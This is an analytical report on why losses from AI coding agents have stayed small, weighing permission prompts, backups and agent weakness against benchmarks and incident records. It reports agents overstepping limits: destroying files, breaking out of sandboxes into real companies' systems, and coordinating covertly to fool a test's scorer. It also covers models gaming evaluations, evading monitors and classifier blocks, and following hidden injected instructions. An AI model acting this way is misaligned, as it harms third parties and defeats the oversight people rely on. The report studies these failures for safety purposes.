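In the scripted part of the study, the researchers tested recovery by applying each mistake twice, once without preparation and once after setting up the minimum backup that the vendor's documentation describes.

| System | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | With the vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
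| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

The backups restored all the data, including the records lost to the mass deletions and updates that least privilege allowed. Conditions were ideal, however, because the researchers made each backup just after loading the data, nobody did any real work before the mistake, and the researchers knew at once that something had gone wrong. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so an attacker or a confused agent could have kept its access.

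Two of the other systems can undo some mistakes without preparation. Cassandra saves a snapshot before anyone empties or removes a table. Agents with ordinary access destroyed protected records on it in 62 of 432 trials, and the researchers recovered them every time. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes by default. The researchers restored these tables within seconds, but a user who noticed the loss after the eight minutes had passed could not have done so.

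The length of that window also mattered at PocketOS. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. The agent used the API, and Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to it. This safeguard is a very small burden on developers, and it works even if the agent has full rights, as long as the agent cannot also shorten the waiting period.

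### Undo features inside the agents

Coding agents have recovery features of their own, such as undoing an edit or resuming a session after a crash. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public evidence of how well such features work in 50 systems, including 26 coding agents, and found 128 reports of real use. The feature fully recovered the work in 19 reports, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

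The total covers eight kinds of feature, including approval prompts, sandboxes and activity logs, so it does not measure how often damage was undone. The two kinds most directly concerned with recovery did worst. Rolling back the agent's changes fully worked in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point in 1 of 27. Activity logs did better, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let a person see what had happened and repair it.

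The failures often occurred because the undo feature reverted too much or too little. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes. The revert function in Kilo Code, another agent, undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. No coding agent in the review could automatically reverse changes it had made in outside systems, such as deleting a cloud server. Some research prototypes can do this in benchmarks, but Hapuarachchi found no public reports of anyone relying on it in real work.

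Of the 128 cases, 98 rest only on posts to a project's issue page, where people mostly write when something has gone wrong, so the share of failures in everyday use is surely lower. AI models also did the initial grading, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label himself. Even so, the review gives a reason not to treat an agent's undo button as a backup. The button works through the same program that made the mistake, and it usually covers only some of the changes.

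### Gating or a third explanation?

A backup that the agent cannot reach could be seen as another form of permission gating, because an access limit keeps it safe. For instance, the agent's token could not delete the copies that saved PocketOS.

But an access limit restores nothing if there is no second copy. The forum user whose code Codex overwrote had none. At Replit the limits on the database failed, and the platform's rollback kept the loss small. The share of damage that people recover therefore depends on more than permissions:

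share recovered = share of data with a copy × share of those copies out of the agent's reach × share of restores that work

Suppose 95% of the data is copied, 95% of the copies are out of the agent's reach, and 95% of those copies work. People then recover about 86% of the damaged data and permanently lose 14%. If only half of the copies are out of reach, they recover 45%, and the permanent loss rises nearly fourfold, to 55%. Permission gating controls how many copies are out of reach. The other two shares depend on whether someone makes copies and whether the copies work, as the failed backup of the Swedish television season showed.

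Backups limit losses only if they exist and the agent can't delete them all. Because these factors multiply, we can't credit a fixed share of the result to permission controls. The clearest solution is to count the agent's access to the backups as part of its reach, and to treat the existence of a working copy as a third explanation for small losses, alongside permission controls and weak agents.

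This also fits the recoveries at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, which relied on private copies kept by their providers. Neither customer had arranged those copies to limit its agent, so crediting the recoveries to the customers' permission controls would make those controls look much more effective than they were.

Backups cannot explain every small loss, because they cannot undo a password leak or refund a cloud bill. When such losses stayed small, the reason must be limits on the agent, its lack of skill, or the low value of what it exposed or spent.

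## Whether agents were too weak to do large damage

One-step harm takes little skill and multi-step harm takes a lot, so the weakness explanation needs a separate test for each.

### Strong and weak models on the same tasks

If weakness protected people from one-step harm, weaker models would cause less of it. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks, each in its own small software project inside a container. It judged both the commands a model ran and the state of the project afterwards. A run counted as harmful if the model carried out or recommended an unsafe action, or if it caused damage such as destroyed files or leaked secrets.

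The harm rate leaves out runs in which the model did no harm only because it failed at the task or refused without good reason, so being unable to act doesn't lower a model's rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 84.7%.

In 289 of the tasks, an attacker had hidden instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. Another 186 had no attacker, but the agent could take a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the last 241, a file in the project contained a warning that the user's request would be unsafe in that project. The Qwen3.5 models, which come in three sizes, allow the cleanest comparison.

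| Model | Harm rate, all tasks | Hidden instructions | Risky shortcut | Warning in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 78.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 77.3% | 76.4% | 67.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 73.4% | 69.4% | 64.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |

The largest Qwen model is 44 times the size of the smallest, but its overall harm rate is only five percentage points lower. The gap is 11 points on the risky shortcuts, which most resemble the accidents in everyday coding, so size helps a little there, but it doesn't help at all with warnings. Hu and colleagues attribute 47.7% of the harmful runs to the model misunderstanding the task, which this report counts as carelessness.

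Two DeepSeek models show how much harm weakness prevented. The newer one, V3.2, had a higher harm rate than V3 (79.6% against 72.4%), and it also failed or needlessly refused in fewer runs (13.8% against 26.1%). Counting those runs too, V3 did harm in about 54% of runs and V3.2 in about 69%. More than half of that increase comes from the newer model getting more done. Weakness therefore prevented some one-step harm, but only by a factor of about 1.3, which is far too small to explain why losses stayed in the thousands of dollars.

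The absolute rates are probably too high, because every task contains a hazard and the language model that helps with the judging can add a finding of harm but can't overrule one made by the fixed rules. When Wu and colleagues tested Caper, they revised SABER's scoring to remove false positives, and an agent with no approver then did harm in 19.7% of 682 tasks. That rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, since it includes failed runs and comes from a different model, but the gap is large. The ranking of models is more dependable. Hu and colleagues repeated 100 tasks with three different harnesses, and the models came out in much the same order each time.

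### Overeager agents

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested coding agents on 500 scenarios with ordinary requests and no attack, each of which could be completed without overstepping. In one, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old settings file holding the only copy of a production database's login details. Three of the four agent products deleted the settings file.

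The researchers made about 7,500 runs with permission checks disabled. Three models ran in all four products. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did something outside the user's request.

| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

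Sonnet 4.6 is probably the most capable of the three models. It overstepped most in Claude Code and least in Codex, so capability alone predicts little. The product mattered more. Sonnet overstepped 25 times less often in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue, than in Claude Code. Lack of skill doesn't explain the difference, since OpenHands completed about 75% of the tasks and Claude Code about 70%.

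Asking may not account for the whole gap, because the products also differ in their instructions and tools, and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. Hu and colleagues saw hardly any difference in harm between their three harnesses. The harness may matter mainly when it changes how readily the agent stops.

Many of the agents' mistakes concerned permission. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 0% to 4% of runs when the request spelled out what the user had agreed to, and in 16% to 21% when Qu and colleagues removed that text. Removing it had a much smaller effect on the full set of scenarios, 2.6 percentage points for the one model they checked. When a person reviewed 50 runs, their automatic judge had caught every real case, but about a quarter of its findings were false alarms.

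Both benchmarks stop at models from about the first half of 2026. In September, Anthropic published tests of later models on software engineering, data and infrastructure tasks that an agent could finish only by crossing the boundary of its simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross in 70% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 56%, Opus 4.8 in 35%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5 was an exception, at about 60%. ROGUE-AI's replications also suggest that newer models do better.

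Restraint seems to be improving, but not because the models are becoming more skilled. Anthropic suspects that the models that overstepped had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks, and that removing such flaws helped later models. Weakness alone never explained why one-step harm stayed small, since even the 9-billion-parameter model could carry out the destructive command.

### How long a task agents could finish

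Long operations are different. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working hours, that it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and METR estimates nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work. With a time horizon of *h* hours, its chance of completing a task of *L* hours is then 0.5^(*L*/*h*). Take an intrusion that would need 20 hours of a skilled person's time:

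| Time horizon | Chance of finishing one attempt | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 hours | 6% | More than 99% |
| 10 hours | 25% | Practically certain |

The model is crude because real success rates fall more gradually with task length, METR's tasks are mostly software problems with no defender trying to stop the agent, and attempts on the same target are not independent. Still, permission controls aren't needed to explain why agents with a one-hour horizon never carried out a long break-in. For agents with a five-hour horizon, whether any succeed depends on how many try, what they attempt, and what obstacles they face.

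The earliest break-in that Anthropic or OpenAI has reported with no human attacker directing the agent happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into other organisations' systems during a test. Until about the end of 2025, then, weakness alone could explain why agents had not carried out such operations. It limited the most ambitious ones for longer, since METR judged in its report on early 2026 that agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were operating inside Hugging Face's systems.

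### What OpenAI's agents reached

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were taking a test of their ability to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to its technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

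The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied users' private data, including a 731 MB file from one account, and put some of it in public repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached the live software. The agents went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

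A weak agent could not have caused the incident at Hugging Face. The company mainly lost the secrecy of data and credentials. It could replace the credentials but could not make the data secret again. Neither company has reported lasting destruction there.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. One agent running it executed code on a Hugging Face server. The credentials it found there let it read only that machine's own details, and the system refused its requests for wider access, so in this case permission controls limited what the agent could do.

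Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On July 19 they gained administrator rights over part of its research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the activity did not affect customer data or its products. In response, the company rebuilt the compromised systems, deleted 22 administrator accounts the models had created, and on July 25 stopped all training of the research model.

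Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, largely with its own AI tools, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to OpenAI's own discovery on July 19, and the company linked the two events the next day.

OpenAI had passed up earlier chances. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity brought down an internal software service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the problems it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

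### A goal that was too narrow for larger damage

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The researchers took no payment and received over a thousand full transcripts, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

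About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A time horizon measured on single agents therefore understates what a large group can do.

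The agents carried out the attack to pass the test. Many of them had an impossible task, and no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in OpenAI's own trials. The agents searched Hugging Face for data on how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Activity there fell sharply by the morning of July 12 because many runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer.

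The agents had administrator-level access and used it to look for clues. An attacker with the same access who wanted to destroy or extort could have done much more, so neither weakness nor a permission control explains why the damage stopped where it did. In METR's terms, the agents had the means and the opportunity, but their motive was small and odd. That motive is a poor safeguard, because a different task could have given them a different one.

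### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described what it found. A fourth case followed in September. The four incidents involved seven runs, in each of which a single agent actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Each agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with it.

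| Model | What it reached | What it took or changed | What ended the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Systems of outside parties | Credentials, one person's personal information, security settings | The run used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The live web application of one real company | Credentials, several hundred rows of data, at least one deleted user account | The service stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most |
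| Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | The security company's credentials | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model, one run | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Credentials | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

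Anthropic says the agents in the first three cases it reported used only basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. These cases are therefore better evidence about ordinary defences than about exceptional skill. Claude needed only persistence and carelessly protected systems, which are common, whereas OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown software flaws.

The data losses were small. Anthropic considers the several hundred rows from the Opus 4.7 case the most serious impact of the first three incidents. The Mythos 5 case could have spread furthest, because anyone who installed the package during that hour would have run its hidden code. The agent did not know the security company existed until the company's scanner installed the package.

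None of the victims is known to have raised the alarm, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the first three cases on July 24, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the January case only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but a copied one can go unnoticed for seven months. The public record of small losses is therefore much weaker evidence about theft than about destruction.

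Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

### Replaying the incidents with newer models

Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation in which the agent could succeed only by going outside its permitted targets. An automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%. The rate was 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

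The rates did not climb steadily from one generation to the next, as they would if skill drove the behaviour. Opus 4.6 scored 21%, Opus 4.7 22% and Opus 4.8 39%, but the rate for Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the group, was well under half that of Mythos 5.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the auditor was looking for harmful behaviour, which raises them, and nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also stated that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true because the runs were simulated. That belief seems a weaker excuse given Mythos 5's behaviour during the real incident. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

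Anthropic also staged a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, made technically easy so that it tested only whether models were willing to attack. None of its production models attacked, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained on tasks that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. A model's training on shortcuts can apparently matter more than its hacking ability.

### The objection that the models were told to attack

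Unlike a coding agent that is fixing a test, these agents had instructions to break in. They also ran without the commercial products' safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. On this view, the incidents are no evidence of why everyday mishaps have stayed small.

The objection is right about motive and opportunity. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run from several points, the model acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, when Anthropic added a notice from that system that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the user. OpenAI similarly reports that, in preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of the original level when they ran with the commercial Codex product's harness and instructions.

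But the weakness explanation is about what agents are able to do, and the objection doesn't address that. Instructing a model to attack doesn't give it the ability to keep an intrusion going for 34 hours. If a sentence in a prompt or a classifier is what keeps the product from carrying out such a break-in, then the model's training and permission gating are preventing it, not weakness.

Anthropic makes roughly that case. It believes that the incidents "would not have occurred had the environments been isolated from the internet as intended". It also ran its auto-mode classifier over the transcripts of the first three incidents and found the classifier would have stopped two of them.

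| Incident | Share of the agent's actions that auto mode would have blocked | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Broadly successful at stopping it, though the model often tried to work around the blocks |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have prevented harm |
| Internal research model | 7% | Might not have prevented harm |

The classifier is instructed not to block legitimate security exercises, which may explain the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's separate classifiers for hacking requests would have stopped all three almost immediately, because the opening instructions described an attack. OpenAI's "auto-review" check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tried it on.

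Vendors ran these tests on their own products, using transcripts of incidents they already knew about. A safeguard can also fail in ways that only a real run exposes. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flagged 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. The monitor flagged about half when it was not shown that reasoning, which auto mode's classifier does not see either.

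The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access deliberately, unlike in some other cases, where the access was accidental. Cutting agents off from the internet would not work for the many coding agents that need it to do their jobs.

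### Unintended actions in more ordinary tasks

The objection is somewhat weaker in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and systems: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form it should not have submitted, reaching data behind an access token or a fee, and getting around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

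The cases that Anthropic described in detail arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for users of the PyTorch software library. None of these tasks was an attack. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as set and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped, which Anthropic calls persistence. The agent at PocketOS did much the same when its credential failed.

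Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It thinks clearer statements of what was off limits might have prevented some of the cases, but concedes that people set ambiguous tasks every day.

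Most of these actions took little skill, and the agent's skill level doesn't explain why they had so little effect. Claude reached web forms and restricted data, where a wrong step does limited damage.

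## What use without prompts shows about the two explanations

A simple argument runs from the popularity of skip-permissions mode to a verdict on the gating explanation:

1. Many sessions run without approval prompts.
2. If prompts were what kept losses small, those sessions would have produced large losses.
3. Few large losses are known, from those sessions or any others.
4. So prompts were not the main reason that losses stayed small.

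The lack of large damage in sessions without prompts doesn't show that the agents were too weak to cause it. A developer who turns off the prompts may still have a sandbox, a narrow credential or a backup, and the argument includes no reason to favor weak agents over these safeguards as the explanation. The fourth statement is probably true, but these sessions are weaker evidence for it than they look.

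The claim that many sessions run without prompts is the best supported of the four. Anthropic puts the share at a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the number of sessions, so we can't say how many times a large loss could have happened but didn't.

### How much should change when the prompts go

The second statement assumes that prompts stop most harmful actions. If they stop only a few, turning them off changes little, whatever else limits losses. Suppose a quarter of sessions skip the prompts and all sessions are otherwise equally risky.

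| Share of harmful attempts that people stop at the prompt | Total loss, compared with prompts in every session | Share of the total that comes from sessions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 1.04 times | 28% |
| 60%, as in Yan's | 1.4 times | 45% |
| 99%, a nearly perfect approver | 26 times | 97% |

Sessions without prompts would have noticeably more losses only if people were very good at refusing dangerous actions when prompted, and the experiments suggest they aren't. The record is too patchy to show a 4% rise in losses, so we should expect no visible jump if prompts are a weak barrier and something else prevents most losses.

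Sessions that still have prompts also provide little contrast, because by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allow rules broad enough to let most shell commands run without a prompt.

The last column offers a rough check. In 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, or 28%, the user had let actions through automatically. That matches the top row, but partly by luck. The reports cover several agents over two years, the 80 include people who had only written rules allowing certain actions, and a user may complain without mentioning the mode. The true share could be well above 28%, in which case prompts do more than the testers' results suggest.

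### Who skips the prompts, and for what work

People choose when to skip prompts, and they may choose the safest occasions. If most users followed Anthropic's advice to skip prompts only in isolated environments, the sessions without prompts would be the best contained, and their clean record would be evidence that sandboxes prevent harm. Nobody has published how many users follow that advice. Some people certainly skip prompts outside isolated environments, because OpenAI traced many of the deleted home directories to people who were running Codex with full access to their own machines.

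Comparing sessions with and without prompts can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose prompts prevent 80% of expected losses, and people skip them only on hobby projects and test systems, where a tenth as much is at stake. Removing prompts would multiply the expected loss by five, but the lower stakes would divide it by ten, so sessions without prompts would lose half as much on average. Anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that prompts double losses, when they actually cut them by 80%.

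But developers also have a reason to skip prompts on their longest jobs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that with prompts on, a developer can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent will keep stopping to ask. The longest jobs involve the most actions, and so the most chances for a bad one. If they do skip prompts on these jobs, sessions without prompts would be riskier than average, and a clean record from them would be more impressive.

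Turning off the prompts also does not remove all supervision. Experienced users, who skip approvals more often, also interrupt the agent more often. The agent sometimes stops itself as well. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Neither kind of interruption helps much against a deletion that takes a single command.

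Much of the work may have put little at risk. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, on a scale from 1 to 10. The vast majority scored low. Deploying fixes to live web applications, one of the riskier groups of actions, averaged 3.6. The scores are rough because Claude judged each action without seeing the whole session, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated. But if agents mostly handled low-value things, losses would have stayed small whether or not anyone approved each step.

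### Which losses become public

Few large losses are known, but that depends on what gets reported. A disaster that took down a bank or a hospital would become public even if the firm responsible wanted to hide it, but a company could keep an internal loss of $1 million private. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* (2026), a commentary on the summer's laboratory break-ins, argues that outsiders know about the severe failures inside OpenAI only because its agents also hit another company.

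Some losses probably also go unreported because people are embarrassed. In *Today's Bite Point* (January 2026), a developer who blogs as rob137 recalled that many people who ran agents without prompts "didn't widely admit to it". Someone who lost data that way has a reason to say nothing, or to describe the loss without mentioning that prompts were off.

The record is therefore good evidence that no coding agent has caused a public catastrophe during ordinary work, but poor evidence about mid-sized losses, which a single firm can absorb and keep private.

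### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, a public collection, seems to show that prompts matter a great deal. To build it, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidate events and merged the duplicates into 487 records, each with a source and a quotation that establishes the event. A real person or organisation suffered harm in 184 of these records (38%). The rest are mostly demonstrations and vulnerabilities that researchers reported before anyone exploited them.

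The records relevant to autonomy are the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 81 of them (24%), and the share rises steeply with the agent's independence.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | Share with real harm | Harm among real attacks and accidents | Harm among vulnerability reports and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
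| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records involving harm rises from 8% with approval to 54% with full autonomy (third column), but Kumar and colleagues do not take this as proof that approval reduces harm. The share rises because the mix of records changes. At every level of autonomy, most records of real attacks and accidents involve harm, while almost no vulnerability reports or demonstrations do (last two columns). Only 2 of the 25 approval-gated records describe real attacks or accidents, compared with 33 of the 59 fully autonomous ones.

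The researchers also adjusted for the mixture of records in the full catalogue by giving every autonomy level the same proportions of each kind. The shares were then nearly flat across levels, at 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones. However, the adjustment relies on a handful of approval-gated cases and can't prove that autonomy makes no difference.

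Even a perfect adjustment would leave three gaps. Nobody knows how many sessions ran at each level of autonomy, so incident rates can't be calculated from the registry. The systems aren't matched either, so an approval-gated assistant in one record may have had quite different access from the autonomous agent in another. The registry also has no record of refused deletions.

Kumar and colleagues label each event by how independently the agent acted, not by the product's settings. They count Replit's agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several damaging commands without approval for each. By the same rule, if a developer had prompts switched on but had clicked "don't ask again", the resulting accident would probably be counted as semi-autonomous. The approval-gated row would then omit cases where prompting failed in practice.

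The records also come disproportionately from a few sources. The largest, security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with real harm. Without it, the overall share of records with real harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Their figures are useful for learning how agents fail, but they are almost no help in judging whether skipping prompts makes a failure more likely.

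### What a clean record can rule out

If every large loss became public and no session without prompts had ever caused one, how low would the true rate of large losses in those sessions have to be?

If each session has a chance *p* of causing a large loss, the chance that *N* sessions all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pN* is ln 20, or about 3. If *p* were above 3/*N*, the chance of at least one large loss would be more than 95%, so *N* sessions without a large loss rule out such rates with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

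*Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses a bound closely related to the rule of three for its own tests. After 15 sessions without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%, and after 30, about 11%. The rule of three gives 20% and 10%.

Millions of uneventful sessions would lower the bound considerably, but the size of the loss matters as much as the rate. If 100 million sessions without prompts had passed with no large loss (an invented number, since nobody has published the real one), the bound on the rate would be 3 in 100 million. For a loss of $1 billion, that rate still allows an expected loss of up to $30 a session. The ordinary mishaps in the invented example at the start came to five cents a session. Lowering the bound on expected losses from billion-dollar disasters to that level would take 60 billion uneventful sessions.

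The rule also assumes that all *N* sessions were comparable tests, and they weren't. If only one session in a hundred could reach anything worth $1 billion, only 1 million of the 100 million count, and the bound for those sessions is 3 in a million. If only one large loss in ten became public, the bound would be ten times higher still, at 3 in 100,000.

The argument's biggest weakness is that agents change. The bound applies to future sessions only if the models and the work people give them stay the same. Codex users went from GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to GPT-6 by the autumn, and the count has to restart with each new model. Sessions with the same model are also not fully independent, because they share its flaws. When GPT-5.6 began deleting home directories, the same accident happened on many machines.

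### Comparing three explanations

A small Bayesian calculation shows how far the evidence should move someone who starts out undecided. All its numbers are invented. It treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although more than one can be true, and starts each at a one-in-three chance. The evidence is that nobody knows of a large loss from sessions without prompts.

| Main reason losses stayed small | Chance of this evidence if sessions without prompts were typical and losses became public | Updated belief | Chance of this evidence if they were mostly low-stakes and many losses stayed hidden | Updated belief |
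|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at the prompts | 0.1 | 6% | 0.5 | 23% |
| Other limits and backups | 0.8 | 44% | 0.8 | 36% |
| Weak agents | 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 | 41% |

The probability that permission prompts explain the small mishaps falls from 33% to 6% if the evidence is as clean as the simple argument assumes, but only to 23% if the problems with selection and reporting are serious. In both cases, the odds of weak agents against the other limits barely change, going from 1:1 to about 1.1:1. A record without large mishaps is almost equally likely under either explanation, so more sessions of the same kind would not distinguish them.

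A near miss can help distinguish the explanations, such as when an agent at Anthropic queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs. Suppose such an event has a 0.5 chance of turning up if either prompts or the other limits hold losses down, and a 0.05 chance if agents are too weak to cause large ones. Starting from the more cautious column, the probability that weak agents are the explanation falls from 41% to 6%, and the probability for the other limits rises from 36% to 58%. Under these assumptions, one well-documented near miss would shift the probabilities more than a very large number of quiet sessions.

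The direction of these shifts is more reliable than their size. Someone who thinks an agent may be able to issue a destructive command but too weak to carry out a long operation would give the near miss less weight, and would be right to do so for long operations.

### The complacency argument

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger objects to inferring safety from a lack of incidents. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, drew attention to the essay. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan and describes organisations that ignore a safety rule, get away with it, and slowly come to treat the violation as normal. Many people partly blame this kind of failure for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

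Rehberger sees the same thing in products that act on a model's output without checking it. Usually nothing goes wrong, and firms lower their guard or drop human review because "it worked last time". He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He worries mainly about attackers who plant instructions in what an agent reads. Past sessions are especially poor evidence of safety from such attacks, because an attacker can wait until the target is worth the trouble.

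The argument has two parts, and the rule of three already covers most of the first, which is about inference. The second is about behaviour: uneventful sessions lead people to take bigger risks. If so, the sessions are never repeated tests of the same thing, because each quiet month leads someone to give the agent a more powerful credential or access to a more important server, and the conditions that produced the clean record no longer hold.

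In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (May 2026), Willison admits he has started to treat agents' code like code from another team, which he doesn't read until something breaks. He trusts other teams because they have reputations to protect, but Claude Code has no reputation and can't be held to account. Each time a model gets the code right without close monitoring, he writes, "there's a risk that I'll trust it at the wrong moment".

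Some evidence supports the behavioural part. The share of Claude Code sessions with no manual approval doubles as users gain experience, and in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who had heard of incidents approved actions more freely than those who hadn't. Neither result shows that quiet sessions caused the loosening.

rob137 defends the opposite reading. On this view, running without prompts was a gamble when models often failed, but "the calculus changes when the risky thing stops failing". Models had become "hyper-reliable" at single commands and code changes by early 2026, so it makes sense to check a finished set of changes and leave the individual steps alone.

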